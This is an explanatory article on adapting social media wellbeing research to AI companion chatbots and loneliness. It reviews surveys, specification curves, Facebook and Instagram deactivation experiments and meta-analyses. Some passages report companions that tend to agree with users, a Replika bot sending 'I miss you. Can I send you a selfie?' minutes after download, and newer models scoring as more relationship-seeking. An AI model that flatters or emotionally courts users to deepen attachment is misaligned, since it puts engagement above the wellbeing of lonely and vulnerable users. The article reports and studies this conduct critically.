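# Using social media wellbeing research methods to evaluate AI companions

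## Companion chatbots, loneliness and what a delayed effect is

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies sell some chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for this purpose, and users can choose or design a character and talk with it at any hour. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT is also an AI companion when someone confides in it or treats it as a friend. Researchers want to know whether using AI companions makes people more or less lonely, and whether it changes how they get on with other people.

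Researchers have asked similar questions about social media for two decades. They have developed surveys, experiments that pay people to log off, studies of rollouts and bans, studies that follow the same people for years, and analyses of companies' records. Several groups are now applying these methods to chatbots. Most chatbot trials so far have ended within weeks, so they could miss slower effects. A chatbot may comfort someone tonight but, over a year, leave them with fewer friends or less practice at talking to people.

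### How common the use is

By May 2025, more than half a billion people had downloaded purpose-built companion apps such as Xiaoice and Replika, and tens of millions used them every month, according to company figures in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* Counting everyone who uses any chatbot as a companion is harder, because the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded.

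The Pew Research Center surveyed a representative panel of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the same survey, only 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

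Three months later, Rainie and Husser (2026) reported a much higher figure in *The Rise of AI Companions*. Their survey for Elon University classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as companion users. The Elon unit behind the survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), defines the term broadly, as people who have used a language model for social, emotional and personal purposes. Of the 1,000 companion users who answered the full questionnaire, 45% described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator. Another 38% called it mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. Seventeen per cent of 27% is a little under 5% of internet-using adults, which is close to Pew's 4%. The gap between the two surveys may therefore be due more to their definitions than to differences in what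 people do.

Only 20% of Rainie and Husser's companion users had turned to AI out of loneliness. Asked which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT and 1% named Character.AI, so a study that recruits only from companion apps will miss most companion users. In Verasight's poll of 1,000 adults, *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% had tried a companion app at least once and 8% called themselves frequent users. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Character.AI's 1% share, unless many respondents counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

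The best figures for Britain come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,028 adults before a trial began, in a sample that mirrored the census. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Any effect that needs months of steady use would presumably fall on the weekly and daily users, and the 33% figure gives little information about them.

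In the newest large survey, Gallup and a research lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion. Gault (2026) reported the results in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

### Scoring loneliness, isolation and wellbeing

Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) estimates that it affects one person in six worldwide. Social isolation means having few contacts or spending little time with people. An outsider can count someone's contacts but has to ask them whether they feel lonely, and people often have one problem without the other. PsyPost's *young adults experience high loneliness despite having large friend networks*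 describes research in which people had the most friends in early adulthood, but older participants reported less loneliness and disconnection.

Most loneliness questionnaires don't use the word "loneliness" in their questions. The best known, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, has 20 items. For telephone surveys, researchers shortened it to three questions, which ask how often a person misses having company, feels left out and feels cut off from others. The Canadian study *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic* scored each answer from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often), so its totals run from 3 to 9. The Japanese survey *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* offered four answers to the same questions, so its totals run from 3 to 12.

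The chatbot trials tend to use an eight-item loneliness scale. In the version used in *The impact of loneliness and social adaptation on depressive symptoms*, one item is in effect about whether the person has anybody to turn to, and another is about whether people are around without really being company. Each answer is scored from 1 (never) to 4 (always). One item, about feeling in tune with others, is worded in the opposite direction, so researchers reverse its score before adding up the total.

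Loneliness can also be measured with a single direct question, "How often do you feel lonely?" In the UK Government Analysis Function's *Loneliness harmonised standard*, the answers run from "often or always" to "never". Britain's Office for National Statistics recommends asking the three indirect questions and then the direct one, in *Recommended measures for adults and children*. In the Health Foundation's *The missing lonely*, 9% of people were counted as lonely using the direct question alone and 13% when the indirect questions were added, presumably because some people will not call themselves lonely.

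Researchers often measure isolation with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale. The person answers three questions about relatives and the same three about friends: how often they meet them, how many they could ask for help, and how many they could talk to about private matters. Each answer scores from 0 to 5, for a total of 0 to 30. A total below 12 indicates isolation. *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* explains that such a score means the person has, on average, fewer than two people available for each of these purposes.

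Wellbeing is broader than loneliness or social isolation. Kirk and colleagues measured it with the WHO-5, a set of five statements about recent mood and energy, alongside the eight-item loneliness scale and the Lubben scale. Large international surveys often use only one question, in which people rate their life as a whole from 0 to 10.

Researchers studying chatbots have good reason to measure loneliness and social contact separately. A companion could ease loneliness while taking up evenings that would otherwise have gone to friends, and a study that measured only loneliness would record that as a success. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, measured both for this reason.

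None of these scales measures social skill, the ability to start, read, sustain and repair interaction with other people, so it needs separate tests. Someone with a large and loyal family can score well on the Lubben scale but still struggle badly with strangers.

### Effect sizes and causes

Totals on a 3-to-9 scale and a 3-to-12 scale can't be compared directly, so researchers convert results into standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how spread out a group's scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one SD of the average. Fang and colleagues' participants began with an average loneliness score of 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, with an SD of 0.77. An effect of 0.10 SD is therefore about 0.08 of a point. On the eight-question scale, that is equivalent to six in ten people moving one answer by one step.

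That effect is small on average, but an average of 0.10 SD could also come from an effect of a full SD on one person in ten and no effect on everyone else.

In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not, but the cause is harder to establish. The chatbots may have made them lonelier, lonely people may seek out chatbots (reverse causation), or something else may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use (confounding). One possible confounder is the lack of a trusted adult outside the family, which stood out among young people who had none of the kinds of friendship Gallup asked about. It could make a teenager lonely and also lead them to use a chatbot. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell these explanations apart from their findings alone.

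Measuring a chatbot's effect on loneliness means comparing how lonely people are after using it with how lonely they would have been over the same months without it. Nobody can observe the latter, but a randomly assigned control group provides an estimate. If chance decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups differ at the start only by luck, and with enough people those differences average out, even on characteristics that nobody thought to measure. The chatbot is then the cause of any later difference between the groups. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, randomly assigned participants either to chat with Replika or to spend the time on an activity without AI.

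A randomised trial can only test the effect of what it randomises. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to nine kinds of ChatGPT use, which combined text or one of two voice styles with one of three types of conversation. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but because every participant had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both.

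### A delayed effect in numbers

A delayed effect is one that builds up, appears or changes sign only after months or years of use. The numbers in the following example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose an AI companion reduces a person's loneliness by a constant 0.10 SD for as long as they use it. Suppose also that each month of use adds 0.02 SD of loneliness, perhaps because evenings with the chatbot replace evenings with friends and the friendships gradually weaken. After m months of use, the net effect is −0.10 + 0.02m SD, compared with how lonely the same person would have been without the chatbot. A negative value means they are less lonely.

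| Months of use | Relief (SD) | Accumulated loneliness (SD) | Net effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 5 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.10 | +0.24 | +0.14 |

A flawless one-month trial of this companion would correctly find a benefit of 0.08 SD. It would be a mistake to apply that finding to a year of use, by which time the benefit has become a harm of 0.14 SD. Real trials fall at the early end of the table. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* reports that, before the Replika study, trials of this kind had people chat with a chatbot for three to five weeks.

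The user might well not notice the change either, because the comfort is as strong in month twelve as in the first week and the loss builds up in steps of 0.02 SD.

The example also assumes that when use stops, the relief ends at once and the accumulated loneliness fades by 20% every two weeks. The loneliness of someone who quits after a year therefore rises from +0.14 to +0.24 SD on the first day, because the comfort has gone and their weakened friendships have not recovered. Two weeks later the figure is about +0.19. Quitting is the right decision for this person, even though the initial rise in loneliness makes it feel like the wrong one.

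Effects may not change at a constant rate, and a delayed effect can be good. The harm might level off after a few months. Or a shy person might rehearse difficult conversations with a chatbot, see no benefit for half a year, and then start making friends. A short trial would miss that benefit, just as it would miss a delayed harm.

### Why borrow from social media research

Social media researchers faced almost the same problem. People choose how much to use, lonely people may choose differently from others, private companies hold the best records, and the effects that worry parents and governments develop slowly. The findings also depended heavily on what people did online and how much they did it. In the World Happiness Report (2026), communication, news, learning and content creation are associated with higher life satisfaction, while social media, gaming and browsing for fun are associated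 with lower life evaluations. At very high rates of use, every internet activity is associated with lower satisfaction. These correlations don't establish cause, but they do suggest that asking whether internet use is good or bad was too coarse. Scientific American describes an emerging view among some researchers that the benefit or harm of companion chatbots may likewise depend on the person, how they use the chatbot and the software itself.

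The methods will need some changes, however, partly because a social media feed shows people what others have posted, whereas a companion chatbot replies to each user, recalls earlier conversations and tends to agree. Two minutes after Claire Boine, a law researcher, downloaded Replika, it sent her the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" Hours of use, the standard measure in social media research, are less informative for companions because two people with identical hours may have had very different conversations. Talking to a companion is also practice in conversation, which may build good or bad habits.

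An AI companion also works the same whether or not anyone else the user knows has one, so experiments on individuals should be easier to interpret than they are for social media. Somebody who leaves Instagram may lose touch with the people who stay, which complicates any experiment that asks individuals to quit. But time with a chatbot involves no human contact, so it can only help someone's friendships indirectly.

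Companion chatbots can also change during a study. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, using another language model to score how strongly their replies sought a relationship with the user. The score rose by 0.95 points a year on a scale from 1 to 10. Social media companies change their feeds too, so the difference is partly one of degree, but a model update can alter a companion's whole manner overnight. A twelve-month study of one chatbot may therefore cover several different models. If users grow lonelier in month nine, the cause could be nine months of use or a new model introduced in month eight.

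## What surveys and correlations can and cannot show

In a one-off survey, people report how much they use a service and how they feel, and researchers calculate whether the heavier users feel worse. The method is cheap and quick. It suited early research on social media because large public surveys already covered the health and habits of tens of thousands of teenagers, so anyone with access to the answers could look for a link between screen time and mood. A 2022 meta-analysis of research on social media and wellbeing, by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, included 226 correlational studies. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, knew of only seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for a week or more.

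### Reported use and actual use

People are bad at estimating how long they spend on their phones. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that had both people's own estimates and records from their devices. The correlation between the two was 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. Questionnaires about "problematic" use, which ask about things like losing control, had an even lower correlation with the records, at 0.25.

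A bigger sample doesn't correct for errors in reported use. If the errors are random, they weaken the correlation a survey finds to roughly 0.38 times the true one, so a true correlation of −0.20 between use and wellbeing would show up as about −0.08. But the errors may not be random. If unhappy people are more likely to believe that they waste hours online, a survey will link reported use to unhappiness even when actual use is unrelated to it.

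Experiments that rely on people's own estimates can have the same errors. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and asked them a month later how much they were using the Facebook app. They reported 23% less use than the control group. Among iPhone owners who read the figure off their phone's settings, the gap was 8%, too small to distinguish from chance.

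### One dataset, many answers

Even with perfect answers, researchers have to decide how to analyse them. They could measure wellbeing with the question about life satisfaction, the five questions about low mood, or an average of all six, and they could include or exclude television as technology use. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) used specification curve analysis, which means they ran a very large number of defensible analyses and looked at all the results together.

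Orben and Przybylski started with three surveys covering 355,358 teenagers: the Youth Risk Behavior Survey and Monitoring the Future in the United States, and the Millennium Cohort Study in Britain. For each survey, they listed the choices a reasonable researcher might make about which questions to use, how to combine them and what to adjust for. One complete set of choices is a specification. The number of specifications grows very fast, because ten wellbeing questions alone can be averaged in 1,023 combinations. They counted 372 specifications for the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, 40,966 for Monitoring the Future and 603,979,752 for the Millennium Cohort Study. They ran about 20,000 of those for the British study.

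Each specification gave one estimate of how many SDs higher or lower wellbeing was, on average, for each extra SD of technology use. The researchers sorted these estimates from most negative to most positive and plotted them as a curve, with marks underneath to show which choices had led to each. Some estimates were negative, some close to zero and some positive. A researcher who ran only one analysis could have reported any of them in good faith.

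The median association between technology use and wellbeing was −0.035 in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, −0.005 in Monitoring the Future and −0.032 in the British study. For scale, Orben and Przybylski applied the same procedure to other survey questions. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the link with low wellbeing was 4.3 times as strong for being bullied as for technology use, and 2.7 times as strong for smoking marijuana. Eating potatoes had nearly as strong a link with low wellbeing as technology use did, and in the British data wearing glasses had a stronger one. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which they considered too little to justify a change in policy.

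A specification curve shows how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, but it can't correct a fault that every specification shares. All 40,966 analyses of Monitoring the Future relied on teenagers' own estimates of their technology use, and none could show whether technology made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spent more time on it. The median result across specifications also gives a poor choice of questions the same weight as a good one, which later became a point of dispute.

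### Checking correlations against experiments

Reverse causation and confounding are possible in any survey, but researchers usually can't tell how much they matter without an experiment. Participants in the 2018 Facebook experiment filled in a survey before anyone left the site, so Allcott and colleagues could calculate the usual survey correlation for the same people and compare it with the experimental result.

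The correlation implied that Facebook use lowered wellbeing by about 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 in the experiment. Adjusting for income, age, education and other characteristics reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Lonely or depressed people may have spent more time on Facebook, or people on low incomes may have both used it more and felt worse.

Allcott and colleagues also considered the explanation that the survey picked up the results of years of use, while the experiment measured four weeks without Facebook. They thought this less likely because the mood reports that participants sent by text message showed no trend over the four weeks. The lack of a trend is some evidence against an effect that grows week by week, but very little evidence about one that takes a year to appear.

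Correlations don't always exaggerate harm about two and a half times, so researchers can't simply scale them down. Correlations understated the harm in a much larger experiment in 2020, in which Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave either Facebook or Instagram. The table shows each method's estimate of how an average amount of daily use changes emotional state, in SDs. Negative numbers mean people felt worse.

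| Method | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −0.068 | −0.045 |
| Comparing users with each other | −0.029 | 0.001 |
| The same, adjusted for users' characteristics | −0.028 | 0.030 |
| Comparing changes in each person's use and mood | −0.026 | −0.048 |

For Facebook, all three non-experimental methods gave estimates less than half the size of the experimental effect. For Instagram, comparing users with each other showed no effect, and adjusting for their characteristics, which is supposed to bring an estimate closer to the truth, made Instagram look beneficial. Tracking changes within each person gave an estimate very close to the experimental result for Instagram. Allcott and colleagues describe the direction of these errors as unpredictable. Without the experiment, researchers could not have known which estimates were accurate.

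The experiment measured only the effect of five extra weeks off Facebook, among people willing to leave for $25 a week. Some of its disagreement with the surveys could therefore come from slower effects that only the surveys would detect. But slower effects would not easily explain why the surveys overstated Facebook's harm in 2018 and understated it in 2020.

### The dispute over small correlations

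In the 2018 experiment, one participant reported being far less stressed after leaving Facebook, while another, who spent a lot of time alone, felt cut off from people they liked. The longest-running argument in social media research is partly about which users to average over when measuring its effects.

Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, psychologists who hold social media largely responsible for the decline in teenagers' mental health, objected that Orben and Przybylski had combined social media with television, and girls with boys. In *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health, especially among girls*, Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) ran their own specification curves on some of the same data and found associations between −0.11 and −0.24 for girls' social media use, several times larger than the 2019 medians.

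They also argue that the percentage of variation explained makes harm sound trivial, and some arithmetic supports them. Suppose that use and wellbeing follow bell curves and correlate at −0.20. A teenager whose use is one SD above average then has a 13.5% chance of being in the tenth of teenagers with the lowest wellbeing, compared with 6.5% for a teenager one SD below average. The heavier user is about twice as likely to be doing very badly, although use explains only 4% of the variation in wellbeing. At the correlation of −0.035 that Orben and Przybylski found in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the chances would be 10.6% and 9.4%, a difference too small to cause much alarm.

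Haidt also argues that comparing individuals misses harm to a whole generation. If most of a school's social life moves online, a girl without an account may be lonely too, because her friends no longer meet after class. Heavy and light users in that school would be about equally lonely, so the correlation between use and loneliness would be small even if the harm were large.

The developmental psychologist Candice Odgers disputed Haidt's argument in *The great rewiring: is social media really behind an epidemic of teenage mental illness?* (2024), a review of his book *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature*. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had found either none or small and mixed ones. Where studies did find links over time, they suggested that young people who already had mental health problems used social media more, or differently. Haidt and Zach Rausch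 replied that the evidence now included experiments and natural experiments as well as correlations.

In 2025, more than 120 researchers with a wide range of views, Haidt and Twenge among them, assessed 26 claims for the *Consensus Statement on Potential Negative Impacts of Smartphone and Social Media Use on Adolescents' Mental Health*. Over 90% of those who responded agreed that adolescents' mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use was associated with problems such as poor attention. A similar share agreed that the evidence for age limits and school phone bans was still preliminary.

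Twenge and Haidt seem right that an average over boys, girls, television and Instagram can't show whether Instagram harms girls. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 the most, although Allcott and colleagues had not planned that comparison. But Odgers's objection that unhappy girls may be the ones who spend longest on social media applies to a correlation of −0.24 as much as to one of −0.03, and re-analysing a one-off survey can't rule that out. If Haidt's argument about whole generations is correct, these correlations would be small whether or not he is right about the harm, which is another reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

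### What Character.AI users say and what they do

The best-known survey of companion users draws heavily on social media research, and one of its questionnaires was adapted from one about Facebook. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. All had used it for more than a month, and half for more than a year. Of these users, 237 also shared their chat histories for an extra $20, with 464,687 messages in 4,664 conversations. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

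Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Among those who shared chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Many surveys ask only for the main reason, and a survey like that would have missed most of these signs of companionship.

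The chat analysis may overstate how often users sought emotional and social support, which came up in 80.3% of conversations. One language model summarised each conversation and another sorted the summaries, and role-play is hard to sort. The supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), includes under this heading a user who wants the strength to carry on a legacy during "an ongoing conflict", which sounds more like a character in a story than a person describing their own problem.

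The survey measured wellbeing with six questions, on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing, but at the same intensity of use, those who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues tested this with each of their three definitions of companionship use, which amounts to a very small specification curve.

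| Definition of companionship use | Linked to lower wellbeing? | Link stronger with intense use? | Link stronger with more self-disclosure? | More common with few close ties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason, chosen from a list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User's own description | Yes | No clear difference | No clear difference | Borderline |
| Share of donated conversations | Yes | No clear difference | Could not be estimated | No clear difference |

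The basic link is well supported, since it appears in all three rows. The findings about intensity and disclosure are much less certain because they depend on the first definition, and so on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship from the list.

Reverse causation is easiest to imagine with self-disclosure, meaning willingness to tell a chatbot personal things. In the donated chats that Zhang and colleagues studied, 60.8% of the highly personal conversations involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die was presumably unhappy before they opened the app. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish cause.

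Some of the publicity was less careful. Stanford HAI's own account, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), quotes Diyi Yang, who led the research, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The study questioned each person once, so it could not show that anyone had become lonelier, and loneliness was only one of the six questions in its wellbeing score.

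People with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were more likely to choose companionship as their main reason for use. They also disclosed more and had lower wellbeing. Companionship use made no detectable difference to the link between a small network and low wellbeing. Stanford HAI reports that intense use among people with small networks went with poor wellbeing, but the paper's coefficients imply the opposite. Predicted wellbeing was 0.36 higher with each step up in intensity for someone whose network was one SD smaller than average, and 0.14 higher for someone whose network was one SD larger.

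That positive link with intensity may come partly from the questionnaire. The "intensity" score combines self-reported daily time, in six bands from under ten minutes to over three hours, with statements such as being proud to tell people about using chatbots. It therefore mixes how much people use chatbots with how they feel about using them, and people who are content with life may also be more willing to express pride. Zhang and colleagues used this score even when they analysed the donated chats, so the study still has the old problem with self-reported time, although it goes well beyond self-reported motives.

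The donated chats are not a representative sample, because the people who shared them had lower wellbeing and disclosed more than those who refused. Zhang and colleagues corrected for differences between the two groups, but only in age, gender, relationship status and length of use, not in wellbeing or disclosure. Donors also chose which conversations to share.

### When use does not predict loneliness

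*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Only 12.24% had started using them for companionship, close to Zhang and colleagues' 11.8%, while 30.89% had wanted to explore the technology. The main outcome was the score on the eight-item loneliness scale, so the survey bears more directly on loneliness than the Character.AI survey does.

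One statistical model accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic chatbot use all helped to predict loneliness, but the amount of chatbot use did not predict it directly.

This result is compatible with chatbots affecting loneliness, because the model adjusted for problematic use, which Liu and colleagues treat as a link between chatbot use and loneliness. If long sessions make some people dependent on a chatbot, and that dependence makes them lonelier, then comparing only people who are equally dependent would remove that effect. Lonely people will also tend to score high on the scale for problematic use whatever chatbots do to them, because Liu and colleagues adapted it from a questionnaire about the internet that asks, among other things, whether people go online when they feel isolated.

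Liu and colleagues also made choices of the kind that specification curves were designed to expose. Their survey asked how often people used chatbots and how long their sessions lasted. Frequency showed no significant correlation with loneliness, so they built their model around session length, then removed predictors step by step to simplify it. Each choice is defensible, but other defensible choices might have led to a different result. The use figures were again people's own estimates.

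The study improves on much of the older work by looking at differences between people. Liu and colleagues sorted the respondents into seven groups by personality, social life and chatbot habits, and found that people with similar patterns of use could be doing very differently. Some reported more social confidence, while others seemed at risk of further isolation. The number of groups was partly a judgement call, based in part on how easy the groups were to interpret.

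Neither survey can show whether loneliness came before or after chatbot use, and both may be true. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that questioned the same people repeatedly. It produced initial evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that using them may then deepen it, though the analysis was exploratory.

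A one-off survey can provide a rough check for delayed effects by comparing new users with long-standing ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend such comparisons for future research, and their data allow a simple version. After adjustment for intensity and companionship use, people who had used Character.AI for longer reported neither higher nor lower wellbeing. This might mean that effects don't build up over time, but it might also be because both surveys recruited only current users. If people who grow lonelier tend to quit, the long-standing users who remain will be the ones it suited, and the survey will miss the harm. It will also miss a benefit if people tend to quit because they have made friends and no longer need a chatbot.

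## Experiments that pay people to leave social media

In a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly assign some existing users of a service to stop using it for a set time, and pay or help them to do so. Random assignment guards against the reverse causation and confounding that surveys can't rule out.

### How the design works

The largest experiment of this kind was a partnership between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Allcott and colleagues ran it before the US presidential election of November 2020, with one trial for each service and the same steps in both.

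Meta put an invitation at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users, all adults in the United States. People who clicked on it said what weekly payment they would accept to deactivate their account for one week or for six. Those willing to do it for $25 a week could join, and they filled in a baseline survey. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups only after these steps. If they had done so before discussing payment, many people assigned to deactivate would have refused, and those remaining in that group would no longer have matched the control group.

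The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks. They offered the other 73%, the control group, $25 to stay away for the first week only. Meta deactivated everyone's account on 23 September. Participants could log back in at any time, but they would lose their payment if they did so early. They could keep using Messenger and WhatsApp. The researchers used Meta's records to see who had gone back, without relying on self-reports. In weeks two to six, about 90% of the control group used the service on any given day, compared with 15 to 20% of the group assigned to leave.

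Leaving out the people who went back would bias the comparison, since those who find a service hardest to give up probably differ from everyone else. Allcott and colleagues therefore compared everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, then scaled up the difference to account for the people who had returned. Assignment to the six-week group cut the number of days people used Facebook by 87.1% of the control group's average, so the final estimate of 0.060 SD corresponds to a difference of about 0.052 SD between the groups as assigned (0.052 ÷ 0.871 ≈ 0.060). The estimate applies to people who stay away because someone pays them to.

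The control group deactivated for a week so that everyone went through the same procedure and saw themselves as taking part in a study about leaving social media. This also reduced the risk that one group would drop out of the surveys much more than the other. The week off probably had little direct effect on the control group's answers, because the group had been back since 30 September and the final survey, which began on 4 November, asked about the previous four weeks.

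### Four weeks off Facebook in 2018

The 2020 experiment reused much of the design of a 2018 experiment. In 2018, Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned some of 1,661 Facebook users to leave the platform for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Those who left gained 0.09 SD in wellbeing, knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People reported spending less time online and more time offline, both watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. The extra socialising is the result most relevant to isolation, since it would be expected if Facebook had been displacing human contact. But these are self-reports, and the 2020 experiment later gave reason to doubt how much of that hour people spent offline.

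After the four weeks, participants reported using Facebook less than the control group did, although iPhone owners' settings showed a much smaller drop. Participants also asked for less money to stay off it for another period. Economists often value a free service by how much people would need to be paid to give it up, and by that measure Facebook is worth a great deal. If a month away lowers that amount, some of the original amount may have reflected habit or a mistaken guess about how bad life without Facebook would be.

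### The 2020 results

Allcott and colleagues limited their main analysis to people who had used the service for at least 15 minutes a day, which left 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Of these, 17,802 Facebook users and 13,480 Instagram users completed the final survey. They published the results as a working paper in 2025 and then in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

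Participants answered three questions about how much of the time they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks. None of the three was about loneliness. An index combining the answers improved by 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook and 0.041 SD for people who left Instagram. Happiness improved most in both trials, and the effects on anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance.

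Allcott and colleagues were mainly studying politics, so the index of emotional state was one of 61 outcomes in their plan. If leaving had no effect on anything, about three of 61 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The researchers had committed in advance to correcting for this with q-values. A result's q-value estimates the share of false positives among results at least as convincing as that one. The q-value for Facebook was 0.002. For Instagram, the uncorrected p-value of 0.016 became a q-value of 0.139, well above their threshold of 0.05.

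The Instagram result is therefore weaker than its headline suggests, but the correction for testing many outcomes is strict for readers interested only in mood. Most of the other outcomes concerned voting and political beliefs, and the same Instagram figures would have passed the correction if the survey had left those out. Leaving Instagram seems more likely than not to benefit people on average.

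In the unplanned comparison by age and sex, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, more than twice the estimate for any other group. The differences between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). People over 35 gained more from leaving Facebook than younger people did, which does not fit the simple view that social media mainly harms the young.

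The 2018 experiment suggested that people who were already unhappy gained most from leaving. The far larger 2020 trials found no significant difference in effect between people who began in a better emotional state and those who began in a worse one. Testing whether a technology mainly harms vulnerable people requires a large sample.

### How small the effects are

An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to the 52.4th. For Instagram, the move would be to the 51.6th percentile. Averaged over both services and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

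Allcott and colleagues also compared the results with those of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, which improved wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average in a review of 419 trials. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. The gap in emotional state between Republicans and Democrats in the sample was 0.48 SD, eight times the Facebook effect. But the control groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it, so leaving either service offset more than half of that dip.

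The Stetson University psychologist Christopher Ferguson thinks the effects are too small to count as evidence of anything. Nicastro (2025), in *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*, reports his view that real psychological effects can be distinguished from statistical noise only above 0.21 SD, and that people begin to notice them at about 0.41 SD. By the 0.41 threshold, the effect of the average psychological intervention in the review of 419 trials would also be too small to notice. The 0.21 threshold makes little sense as a test for chance, because chance matters less as samples grow. The uncertainty around the Facebook estimate runs only from about 0.03 to 0.09 SD, which excludes zero.

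Ferguson's objection about "noise" is stronger if the word includes bias. A large sample doesn't remove a slight tendency for people to give the answers they think researchers want, and that tendency could account for much of an effect as small as 0.06 SD. Ferguson also objects that the three questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety. The results therefore can't support conclusions about illness, but Allcott and colleagues took the questions from an established European survey and claimed only to measure emotional state.

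### Why the reviews disagree

Other experiments have been much smaller, and their results vary widely. Two trials of a one-week break, with about 150 people each, produced estimates of 0.02 and 0.47 SD. Several teams have combined such experiments in meta-analyses, which average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and concluded that the average effect was no different from zero. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) also found no significant benefit. But *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) and *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) each found a small benefit. The newest review, a June 2026 preprint called *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, found benefits on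 every outcome it highlighted.

| Review | Experiments | Average improvement (SD) | Did longer breaks help more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 | Not distinguishable from zero | Not tested |
| *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* | 10 | Not distinguishable from zero | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 0.17 | Not consistently |
| May and colleagues | 10 | 0.25 (depression) | No |
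| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 0.22 (depression), 0.19 (anxiety), 0.36 (wellbeing) | Yes, for depression |

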